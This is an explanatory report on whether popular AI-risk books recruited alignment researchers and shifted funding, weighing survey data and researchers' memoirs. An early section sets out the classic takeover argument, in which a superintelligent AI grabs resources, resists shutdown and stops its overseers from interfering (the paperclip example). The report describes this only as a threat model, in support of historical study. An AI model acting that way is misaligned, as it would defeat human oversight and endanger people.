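# Did popular books about AI risk recruit researchers and shift funding into alignment?

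## The books and the field they entered

Alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers testing for dangerous abilities and AI policy. In 2014 a handful of people did alignment research full-time. By 2025 roughly a thousand people worked in AI safety. Over the same decade several authors wrote books warning general readers that advanced AI could escape human control, and some became bestsellers.

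People in the field often credit these books with bringing in researchers, donors and officials. This is hard to check because AI systems also improved greatly in those years, a few very rich people took an interest, and writers on the internet had been making similar arguments since the 2000s.

### The worry behind the books

The mathematician I. J. Good described an early form of the idea in 1965: a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would design better ones still. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, reduces the argument as it stood in 2014 to three steps. First, AI progress will come in a sudden jump and produce a system that pursues goals and can dominate the rest of the world. Second, almost any goal would lead such a system to catastrophe, because acquiring resources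 and resisting shutdown would help it achieve nearly all of them. Third, unless its designers take great care, building it will therefore end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a system that is told to make paperclips, turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from interfering. A modest target does not obviously help, because a system told to make one million paperclips and then shut down can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it has a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment. Bostrom also argued that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so nobody should expect a machine to become kind because it is intelligent.

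Critics have disputed each step. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, pointed out that a new technology usually follows a slightly worse version of itself, which makes a sudden jump less likely. Burden et al. think the danger remains plausible without the jump.

Most of this argument was in print well before the popular books. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Bostrom gave the paperclip example in a 2003 paper, and Steve Omohundro claimed in a 2008 paper that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources.

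### Trade books and free web texts

A trade book is one that publishers sell to general readers through bookshops, unlike a textbook, an academic paper or a free online text. Seven trade books matter most for this history.

| Book | Author | Year | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Invention* | James Barrat | 2013 | The benefits and risks of human-level and superhuman AI, human extinction among them |
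| *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | 2014 | How machines might surpass human intelligence, why people would struggle to control them, and which strategies might help |
| *Life 3.0* | Max Tegmark | 2017 | What AI could do to society, and the range of long-run futures open to humanity |
| *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell | 2019 | Why giving machines rigid goals is dangerous, and a proposal for building them differently |
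| *The Precipice* | Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential risks in general, with AI as one of several |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Brian Christian | 2020 | The growth of technical AI safety research, its results and its open problems |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | 2025 | The case that superhuman AI would kill everyone |

*Superintelligence* is a borderline popular book, since an academic press published it. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of the Oxford institute where Bostrom and Ord worked, lists two other titles as the institute's popular science books. It adds only that one "can argue" for counting *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*. There is less doubt about the readership of *Superintelligence*, which had sold more than 250,000 copies and had 31 translations by the end of 2020, according to the University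 of Oxford.

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out nine months before Bostrom's book, although AISafety.info, a website for newcomers to the subject, credits Bostrom's with first making the case to the public. Some of the praise on Hachette's page for Barrat's book comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was already funding work on AI risk, and Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Neither needed persuading, so their endorsements are not evidence that the book brought new people into the field.

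Barrat was also unusual in writing as an outsider. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that organised conferences and gave out research grants, three years before *Life 3.0*. Russell's laboratory at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), opened three years before *Human Compatible*, and CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) describes Christian as a longstanding participant there. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Soares is its president. Most of these authors could therefore also draw people in through jobs, events and teaching, so in nearly every case it is difficult to separate the effect of a book from the effect of its author's other work.

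People in the field often list three free texts alongside the books as influences. One is Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning and AI. He wrote many of them for *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that started in November 2006. LessWrong, a website whose readers and writers became known as the rationalist community, grew out of these essays. The others are his novel-length fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the blog *Wait But Why*, which covered AI risk in 2015. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser called the Harry Potter story "a surprisingly effective outreach tool".

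Counting these essays with the trade books would distort the answer. A reader who found them in 2009 did so without a publisher's publicity campaign, and would probably have found them even if none of the seven books had existed. MIRI issued the essays as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in March 2015, but they had been free online for years by then, so they belong with the web texts.

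### The field in 2014

According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest article by Sebastian Farquhar for AI Impacts, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, did almost all the work on AI safety when *Superintelligence* appeared, and spent $1.75 million between them that year. Farquhar counted only projects that their own staff or others in the field identified as AI safety. The figure therefore omits some research that might have proved useful, including work by mainstream computer scientists on checking and controlling software, and work on near-term AI policy.

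That community was tiny. MIRI began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher, hired Soares and Benja Fallenstein in April, and reached four in March 2015. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), "fewer than five" people worldwide were working full-time on alignment when the book came out. FHI had hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, so a generous count might reach five. MIRI worked on mathematical problems about how an idealised reasoning system should behave, and paid little attention to deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. FHI studied the larger strategic questions and did a little technical work.

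*Superintelligence* came out of this small world. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts. Attendees at an FHI conference in January 2011 received an early manuscript, and one of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Russell gave the keynote at another FHI conference in September 2013, according to Sandberg. Some of the people the book might seem to have reached were therefore in contact with Bostrom, and perhaps with his argument, before it was published.

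Other recruitment efforts were under way. MIRI had made recruitment one of its main goals for 2014. It published a guide for students who wanted to learn its research problems and started a network of local workshops, which about 85 people had attended by March 2015. It also gave four talks at gatherings of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. FLI was founded in 2014, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was already doing public outreach.

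### How a book could change the field

Bostrom told Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that he wrote *Superintelligence* to draw attention to the danger, to break the problem into pieces that researchers could work on, and to help people set better priorities for the long-term future. He had no particular readership in mind beyond "an earlier version of myself". By the time of the interview, he thought the danger had received attention and that some technical people, some funders and other influential people in AI now took the problem seriously.

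His answer touches on most of the ways a book could matter. Readers may change careers or, if they are rich, give money. A grantmaker or an AI company may change its priorities after someone senior reads the book. Academics may take up and cite its arguments, which makes the subject safer for their students to choose. Officials may take notice because they read the book themselves or because a bestselling author is an obvious witness for a parliamentary committee.

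These routes overlap. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* to the public and later gave $10 million for a programme of AI safety grants. If one of those grants paid for a doctoral student who never opened the book, some of the credit for her work might still belong to Bostrom, but no questionnaire would show it. Recruiters can also use a book. MIRI ran a reading group on *Superintelligence*, and Muehlhauser wrote that the book had helped explain to newcomers why anyone should do this kind of research. Someone who joined the field after that reading group came in through both MIRI and the book.

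The relevant measure is a book's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the book. For example, a computer science student might read *Superintelligence* in 2015 and start working on alignment a year later. Suppose her friends already read LessWrong, and she would have joined the field in 2018 without the book. She can truthfully say the book brought her in, but its counterfactual effect is two years of her work, not her whole career. The same reasoning applies to a donor who would have given later or to a similar cause.

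The field gained less than two years if the student took a post that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled. The difference was probably small in 2015, when MIRI was running summer programmes to "loosen our talent bottleneck". But someone who joins a field of five people can train or hire those who join after them, so two years in 2016 may have been worth more than two years a decade later.

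### What the evidence can and cannot settle

Dates are the easiest evidence to collect, but it is easy to infer too much from them. Farquhar opens the funding article by saying that AI safety had grown quickly "since the publication of 'Superintelligence'", which may suggest that the book caused the growth. Further down, AI Impacts gives other reasons: MIRI's expansion and the first industry researchers in 2015, then FLI's grants in 2016. Deep learning had also begun to advance rapidly in 2012. Burden et al. write only that the publicity around the book "may have contributed" to the later research and funding, and elsewhere credit the book and deep learning together with attracting talent and money.

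The order of events is more useful for ruling out a book's influence than for proving it, since a book cannot influence anyone before it exists. The publication date of *Superintelligence* is not a safe cutoff, though, because its manuscript was circulating more than three years earlier.

Citations show that scholars know a book and think it worth naming, but not why they cite it. A researcher may cite *Superintelligence* to dispute it, or because papers on the subject customarily open with a reference to it. Citation counts can also understate a book's influence. Bostrom had already argued in a 2012 paper that intelligence and goals are independent, so a researcher who learned the idea from the book may well cite the paper instead.

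Personal and institutional testimony gives more direct evidence of the mechanism, because people can describe what they read and what they did next, but it also varies with the occasion. MIRI's staff explained the same surge of interest three times in a year and a half. In March 2015, Muehlhauser credited Bostrom's book, public warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking, and the outreach of CSER and FLI. In July 2015, the day before a fundraiser opened, MIRI called FLI's January conference in Puerto Rico the turning point and told its longtime donors that much of the momentum went back to early meetings and blogs. A year later, Malo (2016), in *2015 in review*, credited both the response to the book and the conference. These accounts could all be true, but a historian who had only one of them would have misplaced confidence in its explanation.

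Credit from an interested party deserves less trust. The University of Oxford's *AI* is a case study that the university submitted to the UK's national research assessment, which gives institutions marks for showing that their research had effects outside academia. It quotes a reader who said *Superintelligence* made them want to "change fields and work on the control problem". Bostrom uses "the control problem" to mean the problem of keeping such a machine safe. The comment is good evidence that the reader wanted to change fields, but the university does not report whether they did.

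Surveys avoid the worst of this by putting the same question to hundreds of people, most of whom have no book to promote. They can show how common an experience was, which anecdotes cannot. But they usually reach people who joined the field and stayed, and some group books with free web texts. Many record where respondents first encountered an idea, which may have little to do with what changed their careers. Someone can hear of AI risk from a book at nineteen and do nothing until a friend offers them a job at twenty-five. Researchers can ask respondents what they would have done without the book, but the accuracy of the answers depends on how well people can imagine that alternative.

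## What surveys say about how people entered the field

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, offered 242 people $200 each to explain how they had come to their work. It wanted to know which recruitment efforts to fund. It received 217 responses, and a typical respondent probably spent about three hours on the questions.

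Open Philanthropy selected people through recommendations and did not let them volunteer. It asked well-connected people in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend others whom they had become aware of since mid-2017 and whose careers looked unusually valuable. To show how high the standard was, it asked these advisers to imagine that a candidate was about to be permanently excluded from the field, and to recommend that person only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent it.

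Most of the respondents were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021), Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, sorted them by the work they seemed likely to do. The categories included technical AI research, AI policy, broader government policy, research into global priorities, and bringing more people into these fields. A large group had no clear plan yet. The percentages below therefore describe a wider population than alignment researchers.

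### Four measures of influence

Open Philanthropy built four measures from the answers. It recommends giving them about equal weight, since it found flaws in all of them.

| Measure | What respondents did | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Named the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, with no list to choose from | Large effects from any source, including family and temperament |
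| Free-text mentions | Described in their own words what had mattered in their lives | How many people mentioned something, however small its effect |
| Impact points | Rated 34 listed influences from "hindered a lot" to "helped a lot" | Large and small effects, minus any harm |
| Top influences | Named the three listed influences that had helped most | Large effects from things on the list |

The 34 listed influences were organisations, places for discussion such as local groups and online forums, and "works" (books, articles, blogs and other content).

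An influence earned 1 impact point when a respondent said it had slightly helped them to do good, 3 points for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot". It lost 1, 3 or 10 points for the three matching grades of hindrance. Respondents could use each of the two extreme ratings no more than three times, so that enthusiasts could not give everything a 10. They could also give an influence more than one rating, in which case Open Philanthropy averaged them. For example, someone who felt that an author had slightly hindered them in one way and helped them in another contributed (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point.

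Suppose this person and two others rate the same author. One of the others ticks "helped a lot" (10 points) and the other ticks "helped" (3 points). With this person's 1 point, the author receives 14 points, which is a 7% share if all influences together have 200. Most of the author's points come from the reader who ticked "helped a lot", because that answer is worth more than three times as much as "helped". Open Philanthropy acknowledges that one might choose other point values.

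It also calculated a version of each measure that gave more weight to respondents whose careers advisers thought would do more good. If the enthusiastic reader in the example has a weight of 20 and the other two each have a weight of 100, their contributions become 200, 300 and 100, and the enthusiast supplies a third of the author's points instead of 71%. The weights were rough guesses, and people who had worked in the field for longer tended to get higher ones. Weighting made little difference to how the points divided between organisations, works and groups, but it mattered more for the AI company OpenAI, whose employees had high weights and tended to rate their employer well.

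### How respondents divided the credit

Organisations received 60–70% of the credit, depending on the measure. Works received 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%.

Those figures leave out individual people because the list of 34 contained none. However, respondents could name people among their top four factors. On that measure, organisations get about 40% of the credit, people 30%, works 15% and groups 10%. "People" here means those whom respondents dealt with directly, so a conversation with Bostrom would count under people and reading his book under works.

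Even the 15% figure overstates how prominent reading was in the answers. Respondents listed 867 top factors, and Open Philanthropy could match only about 38% of them to a specific person, organisation, work or place for discussion. Some of the rest were too vague, such as "EA community", and many had nothing to do with the movement, such as a supportive family. Works therefore made up roughly 6% of all the factors listed (15% of 38%), or about 50 listings from 217 respondents, spread across all the authors they named.

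Respondents gave much of this credit to a few authors. Rose names seven influences that did well on most of the measures. Three are the works of single writers: Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about charity helped inspire effective altruism. The other four are organisations or groups: the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, and FHI. By their own account, respondents were helped about as much by these writers' works as by whole organisations. Bostrom also directed FHI, so someone who joined the institute after reading him could reasonably have credited both.

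None of the 34 recruitment efforts in the survey earned more than 10% of the total impact points. The most successful earned about 40 times as many points as the least successful. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts would prove more than 100 times as important as the others.

The ranking also depended on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents worked from the list, and thirteenth or fifteenth when they answered unprompted. It advises readers to ignore its own position, since it ran the survey and could see who gave each answer. But politeness to a funder does not explain all of the inconsistency. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one organisation, work or forum among the most important factors in their lives, and later ranked something else from the list above it. Organisations also gained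 about ten percentage points when people named their three top influences from the list, which Open Philanthropy could not explain. Because the answers were so unstable, a gap of a few points between books and groups does not mean much.

### First encounters

Open Philanthropy also read respondents' accounts of how they first encountered effective altruism or related ideas, mainly those of the rationalist community and of Bostrom on existential risk. Their median age at the time was 20, and the median year was 2015.

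The encounter involved someone the respondent knew personally in 79 of the 217 cases (36%), and that person was central to it in about 26%. These people were mostly ordinary friends, partners and relatives, since no individual introduced more than two respondents.

Fewer respondents started with Bostrom's work than with a class at school or university, and classes accounted for only about 4% of first encounters. This surprised Open Philanthropy. Yet the same respondents placed his works among their strongest influences. The most likely explanation is that many of them read *Superintelligence* after a friend, a blog or a student group had already interested them, and that the book then convinced them or gave them something to work on. If so, a survey of first exposure alone will miss most of the book's influence.

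Some respondents named as their introduction a post on superintelligence from the blog *Wait But Why*, which drew on the work of Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Others came in through the blog's post on choosing a career, which linked to 80,000 Hours. Together, these two groups were about half the size of the group that credited Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity.

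Open Philanthropy left the blog *Wait But Why* off its list of 34. The blog was important to only a few respondents, but it came closer than any other omission to being a serious one. Bostrom's impact-points score probably leaves out some people who learned his argument there. It is harder to say how much of the blog's effect is due to *Superintelligence*. Without the book, the blog might never have covered the subject, or it might have done so using Kurzweil and Bostrom's earlier papers.

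Friends and books are also difficult to separate. If a respondent read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on a friend's casual recommendation, loved it and moved on to LessWrong, Open Philanthropy recorded the story as the introduction, not the friend. It reasoned that any friend could have made the recommendation, but only that story could have had that effect. It conceded that it had made no such allowance anywhere else and that the distinction might be a mistake. Counting the friend instead would credit less to reading, based on the same survey answers.

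### Who and what is missing

Scores for an author's "works" are a poor measure of the influence of trade books. Yudkowsky's 2020 score reflects his online essays and fiction, because he had not yet published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Singer's reflects his writing about ethics and charity. Bostrom's covers both *Superintelligence* and his papers, which the published results do not separate, so it is an upper limit on the credit that respondents gave directly to *Superintelligence*. The survey offers no comparable figure for Tegmark, Russell or Christian.

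Bostrom's book also had the advantage of timing. Rose thinks most of the effects in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018, just after *Superintelligence* came out. *Life 3.0* appeared towards the end of that period, and the next three books came out after it ended. Respondents typically took two to four years to go from first hearing of these ideas to being noticed by one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. Someone persuaded by Russell's book in late 2019 would hardly have had time to qualify, so the survey is not evidence that the later books failed.

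Open Philanthropy's survey also misses some of the earliest recruits. It looked for people who had recently become prominent, so it tended to leave out those who had been around longer. Someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and was well known by 2015 would usually have been left out, and so would the few researchers who joined MIRI soon after *Superintelligence* appeared. Early recruits like these could have mattered most to a field of only five people.

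Another problem is that a funder chose whom to invite. Open Philanthropy expected to have missed many valuable people whom neither it nor its advisers knew, and some of those advisers worked for organisations on the list. A computer scientist who read *Human Compatible* during a doctorate and began to publish on alignment, without ever dealing with effective altruists, had little chance of an invitation. Conferences and student groups would have influenced such a person less, so the survey may understate the influence of books outside the movement. However, academics of this kind may instead have learned about alignment from colleagues and papers.

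The respondents were not typical. Rose found them much more engaged with effective altruism than the movement's ordinary members, and 61% had studied or were studying at one of the world's top 15 universities. Nonresponse is a smaller concern because only 25 people didn't respond, although people on the edge of Open Philanthropy's social circle seem to have been somewhat less likely to respond.

The survey includes almost no one whom the books put off. Rose describes the data as mostly success stories, because anyone who disliked *Superintelligence* enough to avoid the subject would not have been invited. Respondents rarely complained of harm, and hindrances made up less than 10% of the impact points for all but a few influences. Organisations and writing associated with the rationalist community drew negative reactions more often than other influences, even when their overall effect was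 strongly positive. That gives some reason to suspect that this style of argument also drove people away, but the survey cannot show how many.

Respondents may also misremember or misreport their pasts. When they said that the best age for them to have encountered these ideas would have been about 16, Open Philanthropy considered two reasons to doubt them. They might have wanted to seem as if they had always been sympathetic, or they might have remembered their younger selves as thinking more like they do now. People who now work on alignment could misjudge a book's effect on them in the same ways.

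None of the four measures isolates a counterfactual effect. The question about top factors came closest. Respondents were asked to compare themselves with siblings or classmates of similar ability and name what had raised the good they expected to do above those peers' level. This comparison removes only the influences they shared with those peers.

### The wider effective altruism movement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey, which anyone in effective altruism can fill in, so no funder chooses the respondents. In the *EA Survey 2020*, 1,912 people said where they had first heard of effective altruism. Personal contacts were the most common answer (16%), followed by 80,000 Hours (13%) and "book, article, or blog post" (9%).

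Open Philanthropy found these answers broadly similar to those in its own survey, and personal contact was the most common route in both. The most visible difference was in podcasts, which had introduced about 7% of Rethink Priorities' respondents to the movement and 2% of Open Philanthropy's. Podcasts had introduced 15% of those who joined in 2020, and Rethink Priorities traced more than half of that share to the writer Sam Harris. Most of Open Philanthropy's respondents had joined before this increase.

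An open survey can over-represent the audience of an organisation that promotes it. A quarter of respondents reached the questionnaire through a link from 80,000 Hours, which could inflate the share who said they first heard of the movement there. When Rethink Priorities removed these respondents, that share fell from 12.8% to about 8%. Removing them all overcorrects, because people introduced by 80,000 Hours are also more likely to follow its links, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. Authors seldom have mailing lists as large as the organisation's, so the survey may under-represent their readers.

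A more serious problem is that the question is about effective altruism, much of which has nothing to do with AI. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, looked at which books respondents had in mind. Respondents named Singer's books most often by far, followed by *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, and then Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. None of the seven trade books about AI and existential risk was among the most frequently named. The survey would therefore count people who found effective altruism through Singer and later took up alignment as brought in by a book, even if they had not yet read one about AI.

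In a discussion beneath *EA Survey 2022*, its team also noted that, in data from 2019, more people in the movement had read a book about effective altruism than had attended a local group. But respondents cited groups considerably more often as important for getting involved. Perhaps books do little for most of the people who read them. The answers would also fit if books mattered more than respondents reported, because an evening with new friends is easier to remember as a turning point than a week of reading, and someone may join a group only because a book had already persuaded them.

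### Since ChatGPT

Public attention to AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but the effective altruism surveys show no rise in the share of people introduced to the movement by books, articles and blog posts. That share might have risen if the new attention had made books about AI a more common way into the field. It was 13.1% in *EA Survey 2022* and 12.7% in the 2024 round, and about 9% among the newest arrivals in 2024. People who specified a book that year still mostly named one by MacAskill or Singer.

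Over the same decade, online communities also introduced a smaller share of people to effective altruism. LessWrong was the most common introduction in 2014, named by 39% of respondents, but its share had fallen below 10% by 2024. Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours grew from a minor source to one of the largest. Later arrivals could find a careers website, a student group or a podcast, while earlier ones had mainly found essays.

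A second survey by Open Philanthropy is more specific to AI safety. Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 article from the newsletter of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking staff, reports results for 329 people whom the funder surveyed in 2023. They included employees of AI companies, staff of AI safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. Each named the four most important influences on their career, without a list to choose from.

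| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |

As in 2020, Yudkowsky's score reflects his free writing, not a trade book. Of the authors in the published results, only Bostrom and Ord had already written one of the seven trade books. At most 24 people (7%) named either of them, and some may have meant their papers or essays. Russell, Tegmark, Christian and Barrat do not appear, although the published list includes influences named by only five people.

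The two surveys do not support the conclusion that Bostrom's influence had faded since 2020, when his works were among the leaders. On the similar question about top factors in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, CEA, the Center for Applied Rationality and FHI ranked third, fourth and fifth in the unweighted results, even though fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named each of them. Bostrom's strong position in 2020 also came partly from questions that offered a list, and the 2023 table has no equivalent. His 4% share in 2023 may therefore mean a modest decline or almost none.

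The 2023 survey probably understates the influence of books. Multiplier notes that some respondents came through organisations that run recruitment programmes, and that people answering a funder's questionnaire may have been thinking of the things it funds. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation with a grant from the funder's team, which the article uses to argue for more such work. An independent survey might give the programmes less credit, but its results would have to be very different to put *Superintelligence* or *The Precipice* level with university groups.

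Despite its date, the survey covers little of the period after ChatGPT, because most of the influences it records date from 2020 to 2022. For the later period, Multiplier gives a grantmaker's impression rather than figures. In her view, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now more often encounter it directly. Her examples of recent popular content are *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the online texts *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, and the video series *AI in Context*. Three of those four are free online, like the essays that outscored every trade book in the 2023 answers.

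Surveys of people who have completed training do not show why they entered the field. For example, MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in the field, but this figure does not show what made them apply.

Books could also be recruiting more people even if the share of newcomers who credit them stays constant or falls. For example, 10% of 200 newcomers is 20 people, while 5% of 1,000 is 50. This may be happening, because AI safety expanded quickly after 2022. To find out, someone would need to ask people who entered the field after 2022 which books they had read, when they read them and what they had been planning to do before.

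## Researchers' own accounts of what drew them in

Survey percentages don't show the order in which things happened to any one person, but some researchers have described that order in memoirs, essays and interviews. David Krueger and Victoria Krakovna took up AI risk as students. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, were already among the most eminent people in AI when they changed their minds about it in 2023.

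| Researcher | First exposure | What decided them | What let them act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger | An admirer of Ray Kurzweil whom he met at college in 2007, and arguments on the web | Hinton's online course on neural networks, in late 2012 | A place on a master's course in Montreal |
| Krakovna | The rationalist community, during her doctorate | The same community | Training in statistics and machine learning, and contacts made through FLI |
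| Bengio | The public row over *Superintelligence*, by 2015 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, in early 2023 | He already led a research group |
| Hinton | Unclear | A Google language model and his own research on hardware, by early 2023 | Retirement from Google |

### Two who started as students

Krueger, now an AI professor and the founder of the nonprofit Evitable, believes he was the second person to enter AI largely out of worry about human extinction. In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls that an admirer of Kurzweil convinced him AI would be the most important event in human history. He also knew that people "in some obscure corners of the internet" expected AI to take over, and he thought their arguments were pretty good.

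None of this changed Krueger's plans. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and in late 2012 he was giving up on a career in music and considering graduate school in any of seven subjects. Then he watched Hinton's course, which included a demonstration of a neural network that wrote rambling text and made up plausible words. Hinton's team had also just won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Krueger cut his estimate to a couple of decades and decided that afternoon to join a deep learning group.

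Krueger had therefore made his choice before *Superintelligence* came out. If a popular book influenced that choice, it was most likely Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 bestseller that looked forward to people merging with machines. Krueger had told much the same story some years earlier in a magazine article, *Facing AI extinction* (2023), where he wrote that before the deep learning revolution of 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. That consistency makes it less likely that he shaped the memoir to suit the occasion.

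Krakovna names no book in *Victoria Krakovna*, a short question-and-answer profile about her career from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). She joined the rationalist community while studying for a doctorate in statistics and machine learning, and it persuaded her that AI safety and the long-term future mattered. She then co-founded FLI. Its events introduced her to AI researchers and led her to focus her thesis more on machine learning, and after the doctorate she joined DeepMind's safety team. FLI dates from early 2014, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* went on sale, so the book can hardly have convinced her. His earlier papers might have contributed, since rationalists read them.

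### Two who changed course in 2023

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he read and evaluated a draft of Russell's trade book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. The book made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman AI, and he followed the argument intellectually, but he still believed that AI research was on a good path overall. Human-level AI still seemed decades or centuries away, the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening, and he was content for other people to study safety.

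ChatGPT changed Bengio's view slowly. He first looked for mistakes and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, apparently without any new design principle. He had spent years trying to add that kind of reasoning to neural networks, so he was well placed to judge how much was still missing. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, signed a public letter calling for caution, and began reading more about AI safety.

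Russell's book may have helped Bengio react faster to the evidence that arrived in 2023, because he already understood why a capable system with the wrong goals would be dangerous. Bengio does not make that claim himself. He says he had lacked a reason to think the danger was close, and a book published in 2019 could not have shown him what GPT-4 could do.

Hinton's concern seems to have come from his own research rather than a book. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he became frightened at the beginning of 2023 while trying to work out how low-power analogue hardware could run large language models. He realised that digital systems have an advantage over brains because identical copies of a model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, whereas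 people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in sentences. In about March he spoke to other worried researchers, who encouraged him to go public. He left Google partly to speak freely and partly because he was 75 and had meant to retire anyway.

Krueger, Bengio and Hinton all became alarmed, or much more alarmed, when a working system led them to expect human-level AI sooner than they had before. *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* mainly explain why AI that capable would be hard to control, and a reader can accept that argument without acting on it for years.

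### Why such accounts mislead

People tend to remember a gradual change as a single moment, and journalists encourage them to. TIME's article *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he reacted viscerally when he encountered ChatGPT, then took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In his own essay, Bengio writes that he immediately looked for the system's failures and became alarmed only later. He also complains there that a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said.

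Hinton has given more than one account of what drew him in. He told Ben Lazarus of The Spectator that PaLM, a Google language model, shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. On PBS's *Amanpour and Company* he named PaLM as one of "several ingredients". A year later he gave the analogue hardware as the reason. All three accounts can be true, but anyone counting turning points would classify him differently depending on the interview they used.

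Researchers also leave things out of their accounts. In his essay, Bengio dates his awareness of the danger to Russell's book. Yet in *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger, one of Bengio's former master's students, describes a long email argument the two had about AI risk several years before that book came out. Bengio wrote 11 of the messages. An honest and careful witness like Bengio might therefore give the wrong answer if asked only about his first exposure. He himself warns readers that cognitive biases are probably still affecting his thinking.

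Another problem is that people may credit a book with drawing them in when they read it because they were already interested. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is by someone who knew nobody who took AI risk seriously before joining a local effective altruism group, where members brought the subject up. The writer liked effective altruism and felt anxious that this part of it seemed so strange, and only then read *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*. The books did not settle the question, but if they had, the writer might now credit Bostrom or Russell with a career that began with a conversation at a group meeting.

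The four researchers are also an unrepresentative sample. Krueger and Krakovna entered the field very early, and Bengio and Hinton are famous. An engineer who read *The Alignment Problem* in 2021 and moved to a safety team would have less reason to write a memoir, and fewer interviewers would ask about the move. All four had made up their minds before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared, so their accounts cannot show whether it recruited anyone.

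### How AI researchers received *Superintelligence*

Most AI researchers never went into alignment, and in 2014 and 2015 many of them thought Bostrom was wasting their time. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it "ridiculous to talk about such things so early". The researcher Oren Etzioni dismissed dystopian visions of AI as a "Frankenstein complex". He agreed that the AI field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, but thought nobody responsible would expect anything like real AI within five to ten years. The press could be ruder, as when Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) welcomed Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015".

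Krueger watched this from inside Bengio's laboratory. He had expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to machines replacing people, or had not really thought about it. He mostly found the last. When a colleague asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and the others at the table looked at him as if he were crazy. He remembers few such conversations before *Superintelligence* came out.

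He writes that virtually all AI researchers found the coverage of the book annoying and ignorant. But he thinks it started discussions that would otherwise have happened much later, because researchers who had been happy to ignore the subject now felt they had to defend themselves in public. Bengio, for instance, played down the danger on Radio Canada and sent the interview to his group's mailing list with an article criticising FLI's first open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the "alarmists". The thread grew to 66 replies, 21 of them his.

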